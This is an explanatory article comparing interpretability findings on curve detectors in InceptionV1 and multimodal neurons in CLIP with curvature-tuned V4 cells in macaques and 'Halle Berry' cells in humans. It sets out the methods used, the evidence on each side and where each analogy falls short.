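# Nick Cammarata's interpretability findings compared with neuroscience: curve detectors and multimodal neurons

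## What did Cammarata and his co-authors compare with the brain?

Nick Cammarata is a researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks. At OpenAI, he and a small group of colleagues examined vision networks one neuron at a time, and twice they found neurons that resembled cells neuroscientists had already recorded in brains. They first found curve detectors, artificial neurons that each respond to curved lines near a particular orientation, much as some cells in the visual cortex of monkeys do. Later, they found a neuron in CLIP, a model OpenAI announced in January 2021, that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". They compared it with a cell in a human patient that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to the letters of her name.

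The two comparisons rest on different evidence. An experimenter can draw curves of any radius and angle and measure how a neuron's response changes, but has no similar scale for varying a concept such as Halle Berry.

### Reading an artificial neuron

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes the numbers that the previous layer of the network produced, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant. In the networks at issue here, a negative total then becomes zero:

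activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the outputs of the previous layer, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Training sets the weights and the constant, and no engineer decides what a given neuron will respond to. An image network applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so one neuron produces a number for each position. Researchers say a neuron "fires" when this number is above zero. The word comes from biology, where a cell fires by emitting an electrical spike, but an artificial neuron emits no spikes.

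Cammarata's group relied mainly on two tools to find out what a neuron responds to. Feature visualization starts from an image of noise and gradually changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, until the picture excites it strongly. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, valued this method because it establishes a causal link, since everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. To find dataset examples, the researcher runs a large collection of real images through the network and sorts them by how strongly they activate the neuron. The top-ranked images show what excites the neuron in practice, and they can reveal a second, unrelated kind of image that the optimized picture missed. Neither tool reveals much about weak responses unless the researcher also looks at lower-ranked images.

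The curve detectors are in InceptionV1, a vision network with around 10,000 neurons. Its engineers trained it to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog. They did not explicitly train it to detect curves. CLIP has a vision side, which processes images, and a language side, which processes captions. Training adjusts both so that an image scores high with its own caption and low with other captions. The neurons that the group likened to human cells are all on the vision side, so one that responds to a written name is responding to a picture of the letters.

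### Where the biological neurons sit

Signals from the eye pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head, where many cells respond to edges at a particular angle. The route for object recognition runs forward from there, through the areas V2 and V4, to the inferior temporal cortex on the underside of the brain. Many neurons in V4, roughly midway along this route, respond selectively to the shape of a contour. The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, lies beyond the visual areas. People who lose the hippocampus and the surrounding tissue on both sides can still see, but they can no longer form lasting memories of facts and events.

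The order of these features in the networks loosely matches their order in the brain. Curve detectors appear in an early layer of InceptionV1, and their counterparts are in the middle of the visual pathway. The Spider-Man neuron appears near the end of CLIP's vision side, and its counterpart is in the medial temporal lobe, at the far end of the route from eye to memory. However, CLIP's last layers are still part of a system that processes pictures, whereas the medial temporal lobe also receives what a person hears, smells and remembers.

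The biological data also come from different subjects. The V4 recordings are from macaque monkeys. OpenAI noted in its announcement of the CLIP findings that the human recordings are from epilepsy patients with electrodes deep in the brain.

### The dispute over single neurons

The group was trying to settle a disagreement within machine learning. Some researchers considered it almost trivial that networks contain neurons for meaningful things such as eyes or wheels. Others thought past reports of such neurons were mistakes, and several papers argued that image networks depend mainly on texture, local structure or patterns too faint for people to see. Olah and colleagues observed that part of the problem was a lack of vocabulary. A neuron that detects dogs and one that detects fur will fire for many of the same photographs, and the two sides had no agreed way to describe the difference.

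If neurons have meanings, then the weights between them do too, and a patient researcher could work out the network's algorithm piece by piece. Olah and colleagues call each piece a circuit, meaning a set of neurons (or combinations of neurons) and the weights that connect them.

They found that some neurons are harder to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and feature visualization showed no common appearance that would explain the mixture. These neurons, which they call polysemantic, make a circuit hard to read. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight may represent any of 25 connections. They also traced how the network creates such a mixture. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They explained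 this as a way to save neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so the network can store both in the same neurons and still tell them apart later.

Almost nobody disputed that early layers detect edges, but there was serious doubt about detectors for ears or faces. Curves made a good test case because they fall in between, only slightly more complex than edges.

Neuroscientists had argued for decades over what a single cell responds to, and they had established methods for deciding it. Olah and colleagues adopted several of these: collecting the natural images that excite a cell, designing artificial stimuli, and plotting tuning curves, which show how a response changes as one property of the stimulus varies. They thanked the vision scientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 on tuning curves and on the importance of studying neurons in families.

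The group also treated the brain as another network in which to look for the same features. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, and some of the same low-level features in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. This led them to suspect that similar features form in any network that learns to see, an idea they call universality, though they described their own evidence for it as anecdotal. A monkey's visual cortex differs from these networks much more than they differ from one another, so if it too contains cells for curves, that strengthens the case that curves are simply useful for a visual system to detect. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called the thought "really tempting" and suggested that the models might be discovering "the basic building blocks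 of vision".

This reasoning has a gap, because some of the resemblance may come from the network's design. Convolutional networks such as InceptionV1 owe their layered, locally connected structure partly to what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats around 1960. A successful prediction would be more convincing. Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" if researchers found an unfamiliar feature in a network first and only afterwards in an animal. Neuroscientists had suggested a candidate to them, the high-low frequency detector, which responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and coarse patterns on the other.

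The debate over single neurons continued after these papers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's history of the field, recounts how researchers looked for one neuron per concept in language models, failed to find it, and turned to combinations of neurons, with mixed results. Cammarata has since revisited the subject in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher formerly at Apollo Research, thought the essay made valuable contributions but wasn't convinced by its big claims. The debate bears on how much a few interpretable neurons can reveal about the thousands around them, though it doesn't settle whether a curve detector detects curves.

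### The papers and who did what

*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 in Distill, an online machine learning journal, and set out the group's research programme. Olah wrote most of the text, and Cammarata was closely involved in framing and revising it. Olah had begun explaining neurons through their weights in 2018, and Gabriel Goh extended the work. Cammarata then extended it to much larger and deeper circuits and studied curve detectors in detail. He also connected the work to systems biology, from which the group took the idea of a circuit motif, a wiring pattern that recurs across a complex network.

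*Curve Detectors* followed in June 2020, with Cammarata as first author. Olah had noticed in mid-2018 that the curve neurons form a family, each responding most strongly to curves at a different orientation. He had also made early versions of the experiments, which he and Cammarata developed together. Cammarata devised a circular tuning curve that shows a whole family at once, and sorted more than 800 images by hand to check what one of the neurons responds to.

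That paper dealt with how the neurons behave. In *Curve Circuits*, published in January 2021, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used InceptionV1's weights to work out how the network builds a curve detector from simpler neurons for lines and edges. They then built curve neurons from scratch, using the same core ideas, and compared them with the trained ones on artificial curves. The hand-made neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. Olah had the earliest understanding of the mechanism and made the artificial version. Cammarata worked out the details and expanded it for the article.

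No author is credited in print with the comparison between curve detectors and V4. *Zoom In* thanks Nick Barry and Sophia Sanborn for their "deep engagement" on possible links with neuroscience, so the idea may well have come from conversation.

The record of who did what is clearer for CLIP, because *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 4 March 2021) lists contributions in detail. Cammarata drew the connection between CLIP's multimodal neurons and those in the brain, "which became the overall framing of the article". Olah and Goh worked through the neuroscience literature. Goh led the research and first discovered the multimodal neurons, and he and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron while looking through dataset examples. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read.

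Cammarata did not make the discovery, but he drew the analogy and made some of the measurements it depends on. He labelled more than 1,500 images to chart what selected neurons respond to at weak, medium and strong activation. He also found that strongly negative values, which the network sets to zero, often have a readable meaning. The charts matter for the comparison with human cells because the strongest examples alone would not distinguish a neuron that fires only for one person from one that also fires weakly for that person's associates.

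### What a parallel can claim

The claim that a network is "like the brain" can mean several things, and people can easily move from a modest version to an ambitious one without noticing.

The most modest parallel is that researchers study both systems in the same way. Cammarata's group varied the orientation of a curve and plotted the neuron's response, as physiologists do with monkeys. This makes the results easier to compare, but it doesn't imply that the systems are alike, since one could also plot a tuning curve for a light meter. The parallel is also limited, because the group could read every weight in InceptionV1 and optimize an image to activate any neuron, while a physiologist with an electrode sees the output of a few cells and very little of their wiring.

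A parallel of response is the stronger claim that the artificial and the biological neuron fire for the same stimuli, stay silent for the same stimuli, and weaken in the same way in between. Measurements can support or refute this, but only for stimuli tested on both. Two neurons that respond alike to twenty drawings of curves may still respond differently to a photograph.

The most ambitious parallel is one of function and mechanism. It requires that the two neurons do the same job in their systems and produce their responses through similar steps. Matching responses cannot establish this, since very different calculations can give the same output. The universality hypothesis holds that similar features and similar circuits form across artificial networks, so it covers both kinds of likeness. When Olah and colleagues extended the idea to brains, they cited evidence about features such as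 curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* describes a mechanism for the artificial neurons, but a claim of shared mechanism would also need a comparable account of the cells in V4.

Goh and colleagues compared CLIP with the brain more carefully in their paper than OpenAI did in its announcement. OpenAI wrote that the discovery gave a clue to what "may be a common mechanism of both synthetic and natural vision systems", namely abstraction. But abstraction is a result that many different circuits could produce. In the paper, Goh and colleagues avoided the term "concept neurons", which some neuroscientists use for the human cells, because it might lead readers to see too much in the artificial ones. They preferred to think of CLIP's neurons as a visual version of the topic features found in language models.

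## How closely do curve detectors resemble curvature-tuned neurons in visual cortex?

Curve detectors resemble some neurons in V4, at least in their tuning to orientation. But the responses of many V4 neurons also depend on where the curve lies on an object, and those of most depend on how sharp the curve is relative to the object's size. Cammarata's group did not test InceptionV1 for either property, and the closest tests on another network gave mixed results.

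### What neuron 3b:379 responds to

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers. Cammarata and his colleagues concentrated on the ten in the third of these, layer 3b, and did their most laborious work on one of them, 3b:379. They argued that its strong firing goes with curves, that the curve itself causes the firing, that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and that it has no unrelated second function.

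Neuron 3b:379 fires in 11% of cases across ImageNet, usually weakly, and activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. The group also looked at the neuron's values before the network sets negative ones to zero. The highest values came from curves like the one in the neuron's feature visualization, and the weakly positive ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves rotated by about 45 degrees. Curves rotated further produced the most negative values.

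Many of the top images were clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. To check, the group traced its activations back to the neurons in the previous layer that caused them. Drawings of what those neurons were responding to showed curves.

Cammarata then sorted his 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. His labels matched the neuron well where it fired strongly. However, strong firing is so rare that most of the curves in ImageNet, going by his labels, fall where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The group therefore weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs:

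contribution of level a = a × p(a)

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's expected activation. The group attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Tracing revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had marked as having none. But he was the only labeller, he began to see afterimages after hundreds of curves, and the people reading the tracings already expected to find curves. The 55% is therefore good evidence that 3b:379 mainly detects curves, but weaker evidence that it detects nothing else.

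### Radius, straight edges and corners

The group drew curves to test the neurons because photographs aren't labeled with radius or orientation. Some of these simple drawings raised 3b:379's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The group plotted the responses as a heat map of orientation against radius.

The active region is roughly a triangle, narrow for large radii and wide for small ones, because an arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians. An arc as long as its radius turns through about 57 degrees, while an arc of the same length with four times the radius turns through only 14. A tight curve therefore contains many directions, and some part of it will match the neuron's preferred arc over a wide range of rotations. A full circle contains every direction. A straight edge, which is an arc of infinite radius, partially excites the neuron in a narrow band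 of angles.

Because 3b:379 responds to curves across a range of radii, a moderate activation could come from a flat curve at the best angle or from a tighter one turned away from that angle. Its activation therefore indicates which way a curve faces much better than how sharply it bends.

Corners were a harder test, because a neuron that fires for anything roughly the right shape would hardly be a curve detector. When the group varied the angle and orientation of a corner, the responses formed two lines on the plot. Along each line, one arm of the corner followed the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve. The response was strongest where the lines met, at the corner most like a curve. The group then rounded the corners in steps, and the peak response rose with each step.

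*Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* (Jiang, Andolina and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar test in macaques. The team recorded 535 V4 neurons in two awake animals using two-photon calcium imaging, in which active cells fluoresce. About 92% of the neurons were tuned to the orientation of curves or corners. The team also showed the monkeys shapes that closely resemble an arc but are made of three straight segments. Cells that were very selective for curves did not respond strongly to these shapes, and cells with a strong bias towards either curves or corners responded only weakly to single bars.

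These V4 cells therefore seem to depend more on a curve being smooth than 3b:379 does, though the two experiments used different shapes and different measures of response. Some of the cells responded to a particular radius, while others, like the curve detectors, responded across radii, but Jiang and colleagues tested only two radii.

The heat map for 3b:379 also contained thin wisps, where a barely perceptible change in a curve altered the activation by several standard deviations. The group took this as a sign that the neurons are fragile, and found the same problem in the simpler edge detectors of the network's second layer. The V4 experiments would have missed this kind of fragility if it existed, because they used much coarser steps, typically 45 degrees of rotation, and a cell's response varies from one trial to the next even when the picture stays the same.

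### Where the curve lies on an object

The classic V4 experiments used whole shapes instead of isolated curves. Around 2001, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor recorded from 109 V4 neurons in macaques while showing 366 simple closed shapes, many of them rotated copies. According to *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation*, each cell responded to very different shapes, but for most cells those shapes had a similar piece of boundary at one position.

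Pasupathy and Connor summarized this with a model that multiplies two bell curves:

response ∝ exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) × exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)

Here c is the curvature of a piece of boundary, on a scale from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp bump, and a is the angle at which that piece lies around the shape's centre. The μ's are the cell's preferred values of c and a, and the σ's are its tuning widths. The V4 cell that fits the model best responds to a sharp bump on the left of a shape. Its angular tuning width is 23 degrees, so its predicted response falls to about 15% of the maximum when the bump is 45 degrees out of place. The activation of 3b:379 is near zero for many curves 45 degrees off its preferred orientation, so the sharpness of tuning is at least similar.

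For 3b:379, the angle is the direction a curve faces, while for the V4 cell it is a position on an object. The two match on a plain disc, because the top of the disc is also the part that bulges upwards. They differ on a shape with a dent in its underside, where the edge of the dent also bulges upwards but is concave and lies at the bottom of the shape. A V4 cell tuned to bumps at the top should not respond to that edge. A curve detector probably should, since brightness and colour make little difference to it and it has no obvious way to detect which side of the curve is the object.

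Mehrani and Tsotsos (2021) point out in *Learning a model of shape selectivity in V4 cells* that V4 cells respond differently to the same curved segment depending on whether it belongs to a bump, a dent or a bare outline. Many earlier models of V4 captured how strongly a contour bends but not whether it is convex or concave. Their model adds neurons that signal which side of an edge belongs to the object, and there is evidence that neurons in the visual cortex do this. The experiments on 3b:379 provide no evidence of anything similar in InceptionV1.

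Size also complicates the comparison, because doubling a circle's radius halves its curvature but leaves its shape the same. A cell tuned to absolute curvature should therefore respond best to different shapes at different sizes. El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy (2016) tested for this shift in *Contour Curvature As an Invariant Code for Objects in Visual Area V4*. They recorded 80 neurons in two macaques, using up to 13 shapes that differed in a single bump or dent, at eight rotations and several sizes. Curvature relative to the object's size explained the responses better for 58 neurons (about 73%), and absolute curvature did better for 10 (about 13%). Neither was clearly better for the remaining 12.

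A neuron with this kind of size invariance responds differently to a sharp bump and a gentle bump at every size, which a neuron that merely tolerates a wide range of radii would not do. Discs might not distinguish the two, because a tolerant neuron responds alike to large and small discs, and a size-normalized one might too. Running the same 13 shapes through InceptionV1 would show which description fits 3b:379.

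### Families and maps

Each of the ten neurons in the 3b family has a roughly bell-shaped tuning curve, and as one stops firing, the next begins. V4 cells also form groups, but these are physical patches of tissue.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey*, measured small changes in light reflected from the brain's surface in three hemispheres of two anaesthetized macaques. They found patches averaging 434 micrometres across that responded more to curved gratings than to straight ones. The patches also responded more to single curved lines than to single straight ones, so the result doesn't depend on the gratings. The patches overlapped little with those for colour (5.7%) but more with those for straight orientations (43%). Gratings with similar degrees of curvature produced similar maps, which suggests that V4 is arranged in order from gentle curves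 to sharp ones. The curve detectors in 3b are not ordered by sharpness in this way.

Jiang and colleagues found separate patches for curves and for corners, and confirmed cell by cell that neurons with similar preferences lie close together, typically within about 300 micrometres. They recorded mostly in and around these patches, so the high proportion of cells that preferred curves or corners to bars (65%) shouldn't be generalized to V4 as a whole.

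Neurons in a layer of InceptionV1 have no such physical neighbours, and the nearest equivalent is neurons in the same branch. The engineers split each of these layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. The curve detectors in 3b are concentrated in the branch with filters five pixels wide, perhaps because they all need filters of about that size. In the brain, patches may form for different reasons, such as the advantage of short connections between cells that work together.

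### Reading and rebuilding the mechanism

Because the group had InceptionV1's weights, they could list every input that a curve detector in layer 3b receives from the previous layer, 3a, with its position and sign, but physiologists have no equivalent list for V4 neurons.

Broadly, *Curve Circuits* found that line detectors and simpler curve detectors aligned with a curve detector's preferred arc have positive weights, while curve detectors facing the opposite way have negative weights. The negative weights matter because the simpler detectors in layer 3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. These weak responses, which the group called "echoes", are gone in layer 3b. The weights of one curve detector are also roughly a rotated copy of another's, so a single pattern describes most of the family.

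Comparing the group's hand-made neurons with the trained ones is a strong test of this explanation, since a missing step would probably have caused a mismatch. The two match, so the described mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour on simple drawings, though photographs are more demanding.

Chen, Srinath and Connor (2025) wrote in *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models* that "almost nothing is known" about the algorithms that generate shape information in V4 from simpler inputs. They take hypotheses from AlexNet, an older image network, by tracing its third-layer neurons back to its first-layer filters. They predict, for example, that V4 cells tuned to flat shapes depend more on colour contrast, while cells tuned to solid shapes depend almost entirely on coarse light-dark contrast. If this prediction holds, it will be better evidence of a shared mechanism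 than matching tuning curves.

### Combing

Feature visualizations of curve detectors show short lines sticking out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, and these lines raise the neuron's activation. Cammarata's group called this oddity combing and also saw it in line detectors and in models trained on photographs of places.

The group offered several explanations for combing and didn't favour any of them. Many curves in photographs have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. Combing might also help to detect fur, or it might have no use of its own and be a by-product of a convenient way to wire a curve detector.

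The group also mentioned "some weak evidence" of combing in biology, from a study that synthesized images to excite a site in macaque V4. One of the most effective images was a round shape with lines protruding from it. The description fits *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), by Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo. If that is the study, its result calls for caution because it recorded multi-unit activity, the combined signal of several cells. It also used an artificial network to design the images, so the lines may have come from the network's own combing. To test whether the lines contributed to the site's response, researchers would need to remove them and see whether the response fell.

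### The same shapes in networks and monkeys

The most direct comparison predates the work on InceptionV1. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) gave AlexNet the shapes that Pasupathy and Connor had shown to monkeys, and fitted the same two-bell-curve model to its neurons. The model fitted many of them as well as it fitted good V4 cells, although it fitted the best V4 cell better than any artificial neuron. The best-matching AlexNet neuron predicted responses better than the model for 53 of 109 V4 cells and worse for 56, but most of the differences were not significant.

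They also tested an untrained AlexNet with random weights. Only about 14% of its neurons had a correlation above 0.5 with the model, and none reached the upper range of the trained network or of V4. Both versions have the same layered design, so design alone can't explain the resemblance.

AlexNet matched V4 less well when shapes changed position. Most V4 cells keep their preferences when a shape moves within the region they respond to, but only AlexNet's four deepest layers had a typical tolerance for position that approached or exceeded V4's. One neuron in the second layer fitted the V4 model very well (a correlation of 0.78) when the shapes were centred. When the shapes were moved 13 pixels to the left, it still responded at 87% of its maximum, but to an almost unrelated set of shapes. Photographs showed that this was because it responded to lines at one angle, whether or not they belonged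 to the edge of an object.

Pospisil and colleagues nevertheless considered the middle layers the best working models of V4, because the deepest neurons seem to depend on texture and context as well as shape. One middle-layer neuron responded to the rounded lower edge of pale objects, especially dogs' paws. The researchers wondered whether some V4 cells that appear tuned to curvature might be similarly specific if tested with enough photographs. The study did not include the ten neurons in 3b. They are also in an early layer, so they would need to pass the position test to count as V4-like in this sense.

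Mehrani and Tsotsos judged AlexNet's neurons a poor fit to the V4 data compared with their own model. But they trained the last layer of that model on recordings from the same V4 cells, whereas AlexNet's training used no brain data. We would therefore expect AlexNet to fit less well, so its poorer fit is only weak evidence against the parallel.

Newer studies use photographs and many more cells. In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) recorded over 1,200 V4 neurons in two macaques, built a model to predict each cell's responses, and synthesized the image that should excite it most. When they showed such images to one of the monkeys and recorded from the same cells, the images produced stronger responses across 55 neurons than the best matches among 5,000 photographs. The preferred images fell into groups,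 including curves, oriented fur, grids and eye-like patterns. The team found that these groups closely resemble the neuron families that Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors had catalogued in InceptionV1.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of the group's comparison, and the result is encouraging. However, the model of V4 is built on an image-classification network, which could make the synthetic images look more like network features. The recordings confirm that the images excite the cells, but not that every detail of the images matters. The assessment published with the paper in eLife called the evidence "generally solid" and asked for more controls, including some to check how much the results depend on modelling choices.

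Training for recognition seems to be part of the explanation. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared 23 networks trained for different visual tasks, and those trained to classify objects by meaning predicted V4 best.

### Is a single neuron the right unit?

Some orientations have no curve detector of their own in 3b. The group suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, help fill these gaps.

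Gorton (2024) returned to these gaps in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector x holds the activations of the layer's neurons at one position in the image, and b is a constant. Each dᵢ is a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalizes using many features at once.

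Some of the features matched the known curve neurons closely. Others responded to curves at orientations where no neuron did. One double-curve neuron, 3b:359, split mainly into two features for single curves and one for the double curve. When Gorton increased the penalty, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve ones grew, which suggests that the double-curve feature was partly an artefact of the method. This early report relies on selected examples, but it shows that the network can represent a curve without a dedicated neuron.

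The original results mostly hold, since the well-studied neurons reappear as features. But someone who recorded only single neurons in InceptionV1 would wrongly conclude that the network could not detect some curves, and a physiologist who samples a few dozen V4 cells could make the same mistake. A cell that responds to two unrelated shapes might likewise be combining simpler signals.

Recording many cells at once is one way around this problem. In *Natural shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4*, Wube, Majaj and Oleskiw (2026) used a 96-channel array in one macaque, and identified natural shapes from the combined activity twice as accurately as synthetic ones. Noise shared between neurons also disrupted the representation of synthetic shapes more than that of natural shapes with the same local curvature. The population therefore carries information about the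 whole outline beyond its individual curves. AlexNet and VGG showed a modest advantage for natural shapes in some middle layers, and the newer network ConvNeXt showed a much larger one.

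## How closely do CLIP's multimodal neurons resemble the "Halle Berry" cells?

Like the Halle Berry cell, CLIP's multimodal neurons respond to photographs, drawings and written words. But a CLIP neuron also responds to a wide range of related things, and nothing in the network corresponds to the role the human cells seem to play in memory. Recordings made since 2021 have narrowed the difference in selectivity and made the difference in memory clearer.

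### The human recordings

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients over 21 sessions. Doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the patients' seizures began, so the researchers could record only where the electrodes were medically needed. They first showed a patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. For each picture that excited at least one unit (a single neuron or a small cluster of neurons whose spikes could not be separated), they showed three to eight different views of its subject in a later session.

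Each picture appeared six times, for one second. A unit counted as responsive if its median number of spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared was at least two and passed this threshold:

median spikes > baseline mean + 5 × baseline standard deviation

The baseline is the unit's activity before pictures appear. Of 993 units, 132 met the response criterion for at least one picture, and those units responded to an average of only 2.8% of the pictures they were tested on.

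One of them was the Halle Berry unit, in the right hippocampus. It responded to ordinary photographs of Berry, a drawing of her and her name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played, but not to pictures of Catwoman that didn't show Berry.

To check that a unit responded to a person and not just to a few particular pictures, the researchers used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They started with a threshold above the unit's strongest response and gradually lowered it. At each step they plotted the share of Halle Berry pictures above the threshold against the share of other pictures above it. A unit indifferent to her would trace a diagonal, with an area of 0.5 beneath it. A unit that responded more to every picture of her than to any other picture would have an area of 1. The area has a simple meaning:

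area = P(r_Berry > r_other) + ½ P(r_Berry = r_other)

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a unit responds more strongly to a randomly chosen picture of Halle Berry than to a randomly chosen picture of something else, with ties counting as half. The Halle Berry unit scored 0.99. The researchers also drew 99 curves for randomly chosen sets of pictures, and called a unit invariant only if its area was larger than the areas under all 99.

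Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed the test for invariance: 38 for people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for food. Eight of these 51 responded to two different subjects. The team showed written names in 18 of the sessions, and eight of the 132 units responded to a person or object and to its name, but to no other name. Later studies found invariance in a larger share of selective neurons. *Concept and location neurons in the human brain* (Mackay, Reber and colleagues, 2024) cites 72% and 77% from two of these studies, and 53% from a third that set a stricter standard.

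One patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A cluster of neurons in that patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". The neurons may have responded to the temple because the patient believed it was the Opera House, although the two buildings also look somewhat alike.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells, hypothetical neurons that respond to only one person or thing. Some of their units responded to more than one subject, and a half-hour session could test only a tiny portion of the pictures that might excite a cell. They also reasoned that if each cell responded to just one of the thousands of things a patient knows, they would have needed great luck to include that thing among about ninety pictures. Their success suggests that each cell also responds to subjects they never showed.

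### The same questions in CLIP

CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs and drawings of the hero, the word "spider", real spiders, and spider-themed icons. Goh and colleagues compare it with a person detector in InceptionV1, which responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The CLIP neuron's range of stimuli is therefore much closer to the human cell's than to that of the older InceptionV1 neuron.

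But CLIP's neurons and the Halle Berry unit differ in what they group together. The Halle Berry unit distinguished the actress from the character she played, while CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to both the superhero and spiders. Some CLIP neurons seem to depend on spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, though the team could not rule out coincidence.

Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's vision side and judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic with some interpretable parts, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6%. These figures are not comparable with the human study's 51 invariant units out of 132. That study tested numerically whether a unit responded to a single subject, whereas Goh and colleagues relied on their own judgement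 and counted neurons for colours, seasons and art styles as interpretable.

The best evidence about a single person comes from the Trump neuron. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that excited it to different degrees. Of the images that produced activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% related to Donald Trump. The neuron fired more weakly for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. To compare individuals fairly, the team searched for photographs of each person speaking at a microphone. The activations roughly followed how closely people would associate each person with Trump. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. produced values well below zero, measured before the network's cut-off. The team described such a neuron as a landscape of associations, with the person as the tallest peak.

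The 30 standard deviations here and the five in the human study measure different things. A human unit's standard deviation is how much its firing varies before a picture appears, while a CLIP neuron's is how much its activation varies across a huge collection of images.

### Ninety pictures or a million

Filling the most extreme levels of the CLIP charts meant checking activations for millions of images. A patient sees about 90. Suppose that 80 of those show other subjects, and that a Halle Berry unit ignores them all. If the unit would respond to a fraction p of all such pictures, the chance of seeing no response is:

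(1 − p)⁸⁰

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%, so the session rules out, with 95% confidence, only a response rate above 3.7% for other pictures. The unit could still respond to up to 37,000 pictures in a collection of a million. The pictures used in the session were not a random sample, so the exact figure matters less than its order of magnitude.

If researchers showed the Trump neuron five photographs of Trump and 85 of actors, towers and horses, it would probably appear almost perfectly selective for Trump. Even including a photograph of Pence might not change this result, because the ROC area depends only on the order of the responses. If every picture of Trump scored higher than the one of Pence, the area would still be 1. Part of the apparent difference between a selective human cell and an associative CLIP neuron may therefore come from how thoroughly researchers could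 test each one.

### What the two OpenAI texts claimed

Goh and colleagues wrote that CLIP has no dedicated neuron for the vast majority of people it recognizes. It represents them with combinations of neurons, and the Trump neuron helps to represent Pence. OpenAI similarly reported in its announcement that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, though the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. This lack of dedicated neurons was one reason for caution about comparing CLIP's neurons with the "Halle Berry" cells. Another was that CLIP's neurons also fire, though more weakly, for things associated with their main subject. Goh and colleagues thought this set them apart from grandmother cells as many neuroscientists understand the term.

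Quian Quiroga had told New Scientist that the human cells lie at the far end of a transformation from visual shapes to "conceptual memory-related information". Goh and colleagues quoted this as "conceptual information" and explained in a note that they had left out the part about memory because it was less relevant. That was reasonable for a paper about an image model, but memory is much of the reason neuroscientists care about these cells. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and his co-authors had suggested that the cells help turn what a person sees into long-term memories.

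OpenAI was less guarded in the announcement. It suggested that abstraction might be a common mechanism, called the resemblance between the Spider-Man and Halle Berry neurons "remarkable", and said that many of CLIP's categories, including emotions, animals and famous people, also appear in recordings from the medial temporal lobe. This overlap in categories is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because internet captions often concern famous people and animals, and experimenters chose to show patients pictures of both.

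### What does a response to text show?

A neuron that responds to both a person's face and their name may represent what the two have in common, or it may respond to the name as one more visual sign that the person is present. Goh and colleagues' typographic attacks, in which written words mislead the model, suggest that CLIP often uses words as visual signs in this way.

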